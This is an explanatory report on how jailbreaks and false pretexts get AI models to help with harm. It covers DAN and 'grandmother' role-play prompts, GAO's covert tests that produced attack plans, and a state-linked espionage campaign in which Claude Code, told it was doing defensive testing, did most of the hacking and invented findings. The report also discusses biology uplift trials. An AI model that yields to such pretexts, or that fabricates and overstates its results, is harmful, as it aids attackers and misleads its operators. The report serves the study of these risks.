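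Recent comparisons partly support the StrongREJECT half of the score. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested several automated judges on the same data and found that StrongREJECT performed well, though a newer judge, JADES, did best. *JailMeter* (2026) also found StrongREJECT's accuracy decent. Another judge in that comparison marked almost any cooperative answer as a successful jailbreak, and was right only 29% of the time when it did so. According to *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), researchers still overestimate success because jailbreaks add noise to answers and pull them away from the original request.

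But even a good judge may struggle with expert material. Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT using questions that someone with internet access could answer well in under an hour. Its agreement with human ratings on those questions is little evidence that it can tell a workable weapons protocol from a plausible but useless one.

Comparing models from one family removes some differences between developers. Ma and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen 3.5, from Alibaba. The two smallest scored 0.45 and 0.40 for harmfulness, while the three larger ones scored between 0.61 and 0.66, though the largest did not score highest. This looks more like a jump between small and medium-sized models than a steady rise, but five models are too few to show where such a jump would be. Variety increased more consistently, from 0.38 in the smallest model to 0.60 in the largest.

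### Models without safeguards

Researchers at FAR.AI avoided the jailbreak tax by removing the safeguards from open-weight models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after removal. They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capabilities" with a simple product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

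Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers. The safety gap is the difference in accuracy times compliance between the model with safeguards and the model without them.

In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but compliance reached as much as 95% after the safeguards were removed. At 95% compliance, the smallest and largest models would score 0.52 and 0.81 (accuracy multiplied by compliance). With the safeguards in place, most models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. Testing only the released versions would therefore not have shown the growth in what the models could do.

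The gap widens partly because of how it is calculated. When compliance is close to zero with safeguards and close to 100% without them, the gap roughly equals the accuracy score. Larger models answer more questions correctly, so their gap has to be wider. The more informative finding is that removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which suggests that they suppressed dangerous abilities without reducing them.

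Dombrowski and colleagues also checked the quality of answers to harmless open-ended questions. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning (further training) typically lowered quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. This pattern resembles the shrinking jailbreak tax, although the cause may be different. A second method, which edits the model directly, had almost no effect on quality.

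The formula overestimates the danger if a model is worse at dangerous requests than at harmless multiple-choice questions, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. They found the same trend in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, but studied only these two families, which are now old and have limited safeguards.

### Do the results support one conclusion?

In all three sets of results, greater ability carries over into bypassed answers, but each set has different weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues could check every answer, but their questions were harmless and their models came from one company. Ma and colleagues had real harmful text from many developers' models but could not confirm that it was correct. Dombrowski and colleagues used no jailbreak that could confuse the model, but they combined scores from two separate sets of questions.

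But the studies are not fully independent. Two of them rely on WMDP and two on StrongREJECT, so a flaw in either tool would affect more than one result. The trend in harmfulness across the 23 models is also weak enough that it could be due to chance. The best-supported conclusion is only that when a bypass works on a short question, a more capable model is more likely to answer correctly.

That could still make a large difference to someone who needs many correct answers. If a task requires ten correct answers and mistakes are independent, then at their average jailbroken accuracy, Haiku 4.5 would get all ten right about 0.01% of the time, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking effort would do so about 7% of the time.

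Gains on short questions may not carry over to long tasks, given the 40% loss in the preliminary agentic test. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that models that performed better as agents also took harmful actions more often under attack, but this finding is about whether they complied, not how well they did the harmful work. Testing several generations of models on the same long tasks, with jailbreaks designed for them, would fill this gap. Finding out whether people can turn better answers into harm would still require trials with human participants.

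## What have role-play and false pretexts unlocked, from chatbot answers to cyberattacks?

People have been giving chatbots invented roles and purposes since late 2022. In the first year this mostly produced offensive jokes, made-up claims and recipes that a search engine could have found. By September 2025, hackers were using the same kind of bypass to make Claude break into computer networks. They claimed to be security testers, a story no more elaborate than the early ones, but the model could now run software and work for hours with little supervision.

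The known cases differ in who was asking, what they wanted and who checked the results. They are too different to show how fast the available harm has grown, but they allow a rough comparison of what people could get from each generation of models by using a pretext.

### The first personas

The best-known early persona was DAN, short for "do anything now". A college student posted it on Reddit in December 2022, according to the Washington Post, which interviewed him. The prompt told ChatGPT to play a second chatbot that had no rules. OpenAI blocked it, users rewrote it, and by early February 2023 they were sharing version 5.0. DAN mostly produced talk, such as conspiracy theories, violent stories and opinions that ChatGPT would normally decline to give. Some of it was made up, because a model playing a character who answers everything will also answer questions when it lacks the facts.

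Other users framed their requests as fiction. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that a programmer had got Clyde, the messaging service Discord's chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to describe how to make an incendiary weapon. She had asked it to play her late grandmother, and asking for a grandmother's bedtime stories soon became a popular way to make such requests. A couple of months later, users got ChatGPT to recite Windows licence keys this way, but the keys were generic ones that install the software without activating it.

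The weapon recipe was hardly a secret either, since books and websites already contained similar descriptions. Nobody seems to have tested whether the chatbot's version would work. Someone who wanted this material in 2023 could probably have found a more reliable copy with a search engine, so these bypasses added very little harm, however often they succeeded.

Developers trained their models to resist personas that claim to have no rules, with some success. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a role-play prompt that worked on nearly every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo never worked on Claude v1.3. Such personas are easy to recognise, but a plausible false reason for asking is harder to train against because many people give the same reason truthfully.

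Tests by the news outlet Cybernews in 2025 suggest that giving a plausible reason for a harmful request still worked on much newer models. According to TechRadar's *Can top AI tools be bullied into malicious work?*, some models gave detailed explanations of fraud, hacking or smuggling in one-minute exchanges when the testers said they were investigating or observing the subject. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet refused most harmful prompts but were less consistent when the request looked like academic research. Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered even when the harmful purpose was obvious. However, the testers scored strictly, counting a hedged, sociological explanation from ChatGPT as partial compliance though it may have been useless to a criminal.

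### What GAO's investigators obtained

GAO's covert tests went much further, because the investigators had hours instead of a minute and wanted a complete plan. They used two scenarios, a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. MeriTalk reports that GAO randomly assigned two of the four services to each scenario, for four tests in all. GAO dates the tests to spring 2026, and Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) says May.

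The investigators used the consumer products Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. They did not use Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted that April, so the results don't show what the strongest models of the time could do.

The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post that draws on the full report, they began with prompts from published research, which failed on all four services. They then improvised, adapting each message to the previous answer. They had planned to give up on a service after 24 working hours, but they got past each one's safeguards in less than 12. This fits the history of DAN, in which developers blocked known prompts and users thought of new ones.

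GAO withheld the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result came from role-play. Homeland Security News Wire lists role-play and disguised purposes among the techniques, but it also lists others that don't involve an invented role.

Each service supplied a method and specific locations, and three of the four suggested timing. GAO's investigators then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews. Experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO called the plans "largely viable", meaning that someone could probably carry them out. The term does not cover whether an attack would succeed, which also depends on factors like the weather and the police. For safety reasons, the investigators did not test every instruction.

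The plans also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and that other answers had inaccurate maps or missed physical barriers. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the errors were in the grid plans. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, he said the two services that designed explosives did not hallucinate, or invent facts. But GAO's results list exact dates only for the two bombing plans, so the wrong date seems to come from one of them. Walsh may have been referring only to the technical instructions.

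Mistakes like these seem to be ordinary chatbot errors rather than damage from the bypass. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that role-play reduces newer models' accuracy only slightly. A planner who visited the site would catch some of the mistakes, as GAO's investigators did.

GAO's report, quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, describes the details the chatbots gave as "not novel" and says many were already on the internet. In GAO's view, the chatbots made planning faster, producing within hours plans that could have taken weeks or months. GAO adds that they could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

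Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline and so had not measured uplift. That seems right, since nobody gave a second group the same task with only a search engine, and "weeks or months" is therefore an estimate. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of the work, IBTimes UK reports. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, which a real novice might lack. Even so, the help was clearly of a different kind from the isolated statements that the DAN persona produced in 2023, because the 2026 chatbots chose among options and assembled a plan that specialists took seriously.

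### Three answers out of 325

OpenAI's response to GAO illustrates how little a success rate per request can reveal. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT answers from the test and judged that three, less than 1%, fell short of its policies, according to Brinsa. Walsh gave FedScoop similar figures from an unnamed company: of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something less harmful.

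GAO's investigators still got a usable plan, because they could keep asking and needed only a few answers that violated policy. They may also have combined answers that each looked acceptable, which would increase the harm but not the count of policy violations.

OpenAI later sent the requests behind those 325 answers to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. It also said the new model refused the prompts that had produced the three bad answers. This is some evidence of improvement, though nobody outside the company has verified it. The test also reused messages that investigators had written in response to the old model, whereas someone facing GPT-6 Astra would adapt to its answers. Investigators would have to start again and do the same to find out whether the new safeguards hold.

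One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether the removals were safeguards or errors.

### Help without a bypass

Some chatbots had few safeguards for a pretext to bypass. In November and December 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots in 18 scenarios. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, political assassinations or attacks on synagogues. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%.

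These identities were also invented, but posing as a boy planning a school shooting gives a chatbot every reason to refuse, whereas posing as a security tester gives it a reason to help. In most of these conversations, therefore, the testers did not need to get around the safeguard, because it was missing or failed on its own.

The chatbots differed widely. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97% of them, while Claude discouraged the user 76% of the time. Differences in capability are unlikely to explain this, because much of the help was simple. For example, ChatGPT supplied campus maps, and Character.AI gave the address of a political party's headquarters. The results more likely reflect what each company had trained or configured its product to refuse.

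Simple help of this sort may add little to what a search engine offers. But when a chatbot rarely refuses, the chance of a bypass in the formula for extra harm is already close to 100%. If the company behind it switches to a more capable model, users get the full benefit without needing a jailbreak.

The 75% can't be compared with GAO's four successes out of four, since one is a share of responses and the other a share of services. Claude appears in both tests, though. According to Engadget, it was the only chatbot that reliably discouraged the simulated attackers, who announced a violent purpose. A few months later, GAO's investigators tested a different skill by hiding their purpose and trying repeatedly, and they got an attack plan from Claude.

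### A pretext that produced actions

In GAO's tests, a person would still have had to carry out the plan, but in the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, the model carried out much of the operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group connected Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run software, to standard hacking tools.

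The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, and says the attackers got past that training mainly through role-play. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity companies and to be using Claude for defensive testing. They also gave Claude small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, without the context that would have revealed their purpose.

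Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work independently. Human operators chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. At its busiest, the system sent several requests per second, faster than anyone could type.

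Claude also made things up and often overstated what it had found. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Having to check its results slowed the operators down. Anthropic describes these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### How much did Claude contribute?

Even if "a handful" means five or six, the attackers got into no more than about one in five of their targets. They had money, organisation and experience, and had built the software that divided up the work and tracked it. Anthropic says they relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools. Claude mostly supplied labour, which let a small team attack many organisations at once.

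A state-sponsored group could have broken into at least some of these networks without Claude, though perhaps more slowly. The 80–90% figure is therefore not the share of the harm that Claude caused, and nobody has measured how much Claude's help added.

Several outside researchers told Ars Technica in November 2025, after Anthropic published its report, that AI resembled earlier hacking toolkits, which were useful but did not transform what attackers could do. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned why models that often frustrate honest users would do so much of what attackers asked. Others complained that they could not check Anthropic's account, because the report names no victims and includes none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders normally share after an attack.

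Anthropic also has an interest in how people see the case, since it recommends in the report that security teams use AI for defence, and it sells such AI. But it also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that its model had invented results. The basic account is believable, but the claim about the share of work is based on Anthropic's reading of its own logs.

Anthropic concludes more broadly that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. The GTG-1002 case can't confirm this, because its operators were professionals. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a more relevant case from February 2026, in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on poorly protected devices. The attacker got into some of them with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The attack succeeded against weak passwords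 and missing login checks, so it suggests that AI can help a novice attack many easy targets, but it provides little evidence about whether a novice could get into a well-defended company.

### From half an attack to a whole one

Anthropic says that before the espionage campaign, its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested how far newer models can get without a human operator in a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from the first exploration to full control.

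Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version finished it in 6 of 10.

A small gain in reliability can produce a change of this size. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish the attack 30% of the time, and about 98% to finish it 60% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and a capable model can recover from some mistakes. The gap between the two versions of Mythos could also be luck, since with ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The comparison with Opus 4.6, which on average stopped halfway, is firmer.

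At these rates, an attacker who made three independent attempts would succeed at least once 66% of the time with the first version of Mythos and 94% with the newer one. Against a real company, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the results probably overstate what the same models would achieve against a well-protected network.

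The simulation also tests only whether a model can carry out an attack. It shows what a successful pretext could make possible, but not how often a pretext would get a released model to attempt the attack, or how long it would keep working. The operators of GTG-1002 had to supervise Claude and discard its false findings. A model that could reliably finish an attack by itself would leave them with less to do, and would also be more useful to someone who couldn't have supervised it.

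### What changes when a model can act

A chatbot's answer is useful only to someone who can carry out the instructions. Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot can plan a holiday, but an AI agent may one day be able to book it. For the attacks in GAO's test, a person would still have to get the materials and go to the site. In a cyberattack, most of the remaining work happens on a computer, where an agent can do it. An attacker whose pretext works on an agent can therefore get by with less skill and time than before.

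An attacker can also test a stolen password by trying to log in, whereas someone with a plan for a physical attack can't easily find out whether the instructions are right. Even GAO had to rely on a bomb squad commander's opinion. Claude's fabrications were a nuisance in 2025, but an agent that tests its own findings can discard the false ones, so such errors should protect targets less as models improve. A tool described in GAO's report used similar feedback to refine malicious software. In June 2026, investigators found that an attacker had set several AI agents to test such software against different security products and report the results.

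However, safeguards get more chances to stop an agent than a chatbot. Someone planning an attack may need only a few harmful answers from a chatbot, whereas an agent carrying one out can involve thousands of requests. If safeguards had an independent 5% chance of stopping the agent at each of 32 steps, they would stop it in about 81% of attempts. Sustained activity can also expose an attack, as Anthropic says eventually happened with GTG-1002. But Anthropic then took ten days to work out the full extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them, and by then the attackers had already taken data from some of the victims.

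### Why a lie about purpose is hard to detect

Security companies ask models to do much of what GTG-1002 asked for, because their customers pay them to search networks for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The text of a request doesn't prove that the network's owner has agreed to the test.

A more capable model may detect when a story contradicts itself or doesn't match the work, but it can't tell a consistent lie from the truth if both produce the same words. Walsh told FedScoop that working out the reason behind a question is beyond current technology, and GAO had earlier cited the same difficulty as a reason misuse is possible. The problem also affects role-play in other areas. For example, a novelist and a person at risk of self-harm can both present a question as fiction.

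Even a good detector of false pretexts would flag mostly innocent people, because honest users far outnumber attackers. Suppose 100,000 people ask for help with testing a network and 100 of them are lying about why. A detector that catches 90% of the liars and wrongly flags 5% of the honest users would flag 90 attackers and 4,995 honest testers, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be attackers. Blocking everyone flagged would turn away thousands of legitimate users to stop 90 attackers, while blocking only the most suspicious would let more attackers through.

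The right balance between refusing honest requests and letting liars through depends on what the model can do. Letting a few liars through does little harm when they get a paragraph of public information, but the same error rate does much more harm when they get a working break-in. Developers therefore have a reason to refuse more honest requests as models improve, as Anthropic did when it widened the safety margin for Fable 5.

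Some misuse needs no pretext because the tasks are ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scammers in Cambodia who used ChatGPT to translate messages, analyse accounts and write reports for their managers. A few users even gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. Another group had ChatGPT write in the style of a lawyer, but the role was meant to deceive the victims, not the model.

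Refusal does not always prevent the harm either. In the same report, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider operation involved at least hundreds of staff and ran other AI models on its own computers, so losing ChatGPT's help may have made little difference.

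Better evidence about a user's purpose has to come from outside the conversation. A company can check who its customers are, ask for proof that a network's owner has agreed to a test, or watch what an account does over time. Weak evidence is easy to fake. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, treats paid accounts based in the United States as lower risk than free or foreign ones, and pointed out that GAO had used such accounts. GAO's undercover investigators got that status by paying for a subscription. Stronger checks take time and exclude some honest users, especially independent researchers and small firms that can't easily prove what they do.

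## Does dangerous information from a bypassed model make people more able to cause harm?

Researchers have studied this question most closely in biology and chemistry. In these fields, AI models make novices much better at written work, such as answering hard questions or planning an experiment. The evidence that models make novices better at laboratory work is weaker. The one large laboratory trial found no significant gain on its main measure, but it used models from mid-2025 and was too small to detect a moderate gain. Trained scientists may benefit more than novices, although most of the evidence for this comes from an AI developer.

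Even with a bypassed model's advice, someone who wants to harm people with a pathogen or poison has to get materials, do laboratory work that often fails, and then use the result.

### What the models know

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared models with human specialists. Its researchers wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best model's biology score was about 60% higher than the experts' in relative terms, which works out to about 61%.

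Some of the questions were about troubleshooting, with a description of a failed experiment and a request for what to do about it. Experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models did almost 90% better, or about 83%. Another test included photographs, such as one of a petri dish, with questions a beginner might ask. Models overtook the experts on that test in mid-2025.

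These results show that a model can give good advice when someone describes the problem well, but not that a novice would notice the problem, describe it properly or manage to follow the advice. Language models graded the troubleshooting answers, and AISI says it is still working on how to check that kind of grading.

A successful bypass can make most of this knowledge available. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, and the forbidden answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

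### Planning on paper

Much of the worry about chatbots and pathogens began with a classroom experiment in 2023. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, within an hour chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and described how someone could make them. The experiment did not show how much of this the students could have found with a search engine.

Later studies added a comparison group. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail, so if one in five people could do it with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean slightly more than half could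 do it with a model.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Access to several mid-2025 models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is again an odds ratio, while accuracy itself slightly more than tripled. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without them, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

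Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure is based mostly on free-text answers, so it could include people who met a refusal and didn't mention it. Even so, safeguards don't seem to have hindered many participants.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not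 know which group each sample came from.

Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as many times as they liked.

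The models ran without safety classifiers. The trial therefore approximates a bypass that always gets past the classifiers and carries no jailbreak tax.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

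The p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Only the last row has a p-value below the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it is one of many comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

There were other signs that the models helped. People who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and as a group they did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

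### How much can nine successes show?

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If two more people with access to models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8%.

The confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. A much larger effect, such as a fivefold increase, is unlikely for novices like these using the models of the time.

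Before the results came out, forecasters and subject experts predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish. Both predictions were much too high, though the ratio between them, slightly more than two to one, lies within the interval. They underestimated how hard the work was, but they may have been right about how much models help.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group.

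Failing to detect a doubling in novices' success rate matters when the possible harm is very large. Hong and colleagues used the pooled analysis to estimate that the model group's success rate on the core tasks was 1.32 times the internet group's. At that ratio, 87 of 1,000 novices would succeed with a model, compared with 66 at the internet group's rate. The interval around the estimate (0.69 to 2.35) also includes a decrease, and anyone who completed the tasks would still be a long way from having a weapon.

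Forecasters expect the risk of harm to rise by less than laboratory uplift does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That would make sense if laboratory work is only one of several barriers to causing an outbreak.

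The results are also getting old. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that developers released four leading models during the trial. He proposes repeating such trials about every six months and says that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than the cost, which was $1.9 million for this trial. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026.

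### Why good answers did not lead to finished work

Assembling DNA was one of the hardest tasks, and the models often gave incorrect sequences or recommended unsuitable materials. The novices may not have known enough to notice. People with models ordered their first materials sooner, but their orders were correct about as often as those of people without models. AISI had seen a similar weakness in its own tests, where models could find the right sequences online but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

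Many participants also made limited use of the models' capabilities. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

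In Zhang and colleagues' study, too, the user was often the limiting factor. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%, so the novices must have rejected or overlooked many correct answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether more practice would solve this. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Either result could be misleading, since people may use a model heavily because they are determined or because their work is going badly.

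Some of these obstacles could shrink as models improve. A model that stopped giving wrong sequences would remove an error that novices can't easily catch, but a better model may be less help to someone who handles the cells poorly.

### Trained scientists and newer models

The most detailed public evidence on a 2026 model is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released that June. They are two versions of the same model: Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners. Someone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards could therefore get help close to what Mythos 5 offers.

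In one exercise, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the other three teams produced better plans than any of the teams with a specialist. Graders estimated that such plans would normally take 40 to 95 working days.

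Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but with three teams on each side, this ranking could easily occur even if specialists kept a modest advantage. Nobody did the exercise without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate.

Other trials were closer to misuse. In one, chemists with PhDs worked on a new chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift for the group with the model, though participants mostly rated it as moderate. In a biology trial, five teams of three planned a catastrophic scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least for acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps.

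Testers also found that the model invented citations and data, made calculation errors that could have ruined an experiment, and tended to present overly optimistic plans. The company could not test the biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so it doesn't know whether they would work.

Chemistry testers who already knew more got more from the model. Experts can ask better questions and catch more mistakes, which may explain why Anthropic is concerned about well-resourced teams even though the evidence on novices is mixed. However, these trials compared very few people and tested planning, not laboratory work.

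### How developers rate their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

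In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". OpenAI has a comparable "High" level for biology and chemistry, which it first applied in July 2025.

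These ratings can be precautions as well as findings. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous uplift. Opus 4 was one of the models available in Hong and colleagues' trial, where people with models were no more likely to complete the core sequence than people without them. The two results are compatible because Anthropic had tested planning, and because concluding that uplift cannot be ruled out requires much less evidence than showing that a model helps.

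Developers mostly assess their own models. Anthropic brought in outside specialists to test Mythos 5 and grade some of the work, but it defined the thresholds and made the final decision. A company has a commercial reason to stay below a threshold that would require costly protections. In its review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that the assessment depends on labour-intensive tests run by people, which outsiders would find hard to repeat.

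### What ChatGPT users asked for

A Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 gives some idea of how many people seek this kind of help, which controlled trials can't measure. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and the law does not require it to.

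CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) links a surge in requests for such instructions to an upgrade of ChatGPT that summer, and describes the answers as workable. Neither outlet mentions anyone testing the instructions or using them to make anything. Some of the users may have been students, novelists or curious people, and it is unclear how many used a jailbreak.

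The investigation also raises doubts about how stable a developer's rating is. OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. The Decoder reports that the company lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives had also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

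### Is practical skill the real barrier?

Developers often reply to such reports that the information is already public and that an untrained person couldn't use it. According to GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, companies said the alarming examples journalists published did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Experts in the same coverage agreed that chatbots alone don't make complex biological weapons easy to produce, and they found technical errors in one long protocol.

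Public information can still be hard to find, and much of a model's value may come from finding the right source and picking out what matters. When Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper for one virology task, the advantage of having a model disappeared. People scored 58% without a model and 53% with one. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

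The claim about skill is stronger, but "skill" covers several things, and manual skill was not always the main obstacle in the laboratory trial. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which many experts had thought would be hard to learn without a mentor because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials.

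Part of a scientist's skill is knowing what to do when an experiment fails. Novices normally learn this from more experienced colleagues, and a model that troubleshoots well could provide some of the same help. The faster progress at growing cells fits this idea, but the low completion rate for the core sequence suggests that the help was limited in 2025.

A model can help less with equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and did not ask them to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine the tasks without attracting attention. The trial may therefore overstate what a novice could do alone, though it may also understate what the models could contribute, because the participants had limited experience with AI.

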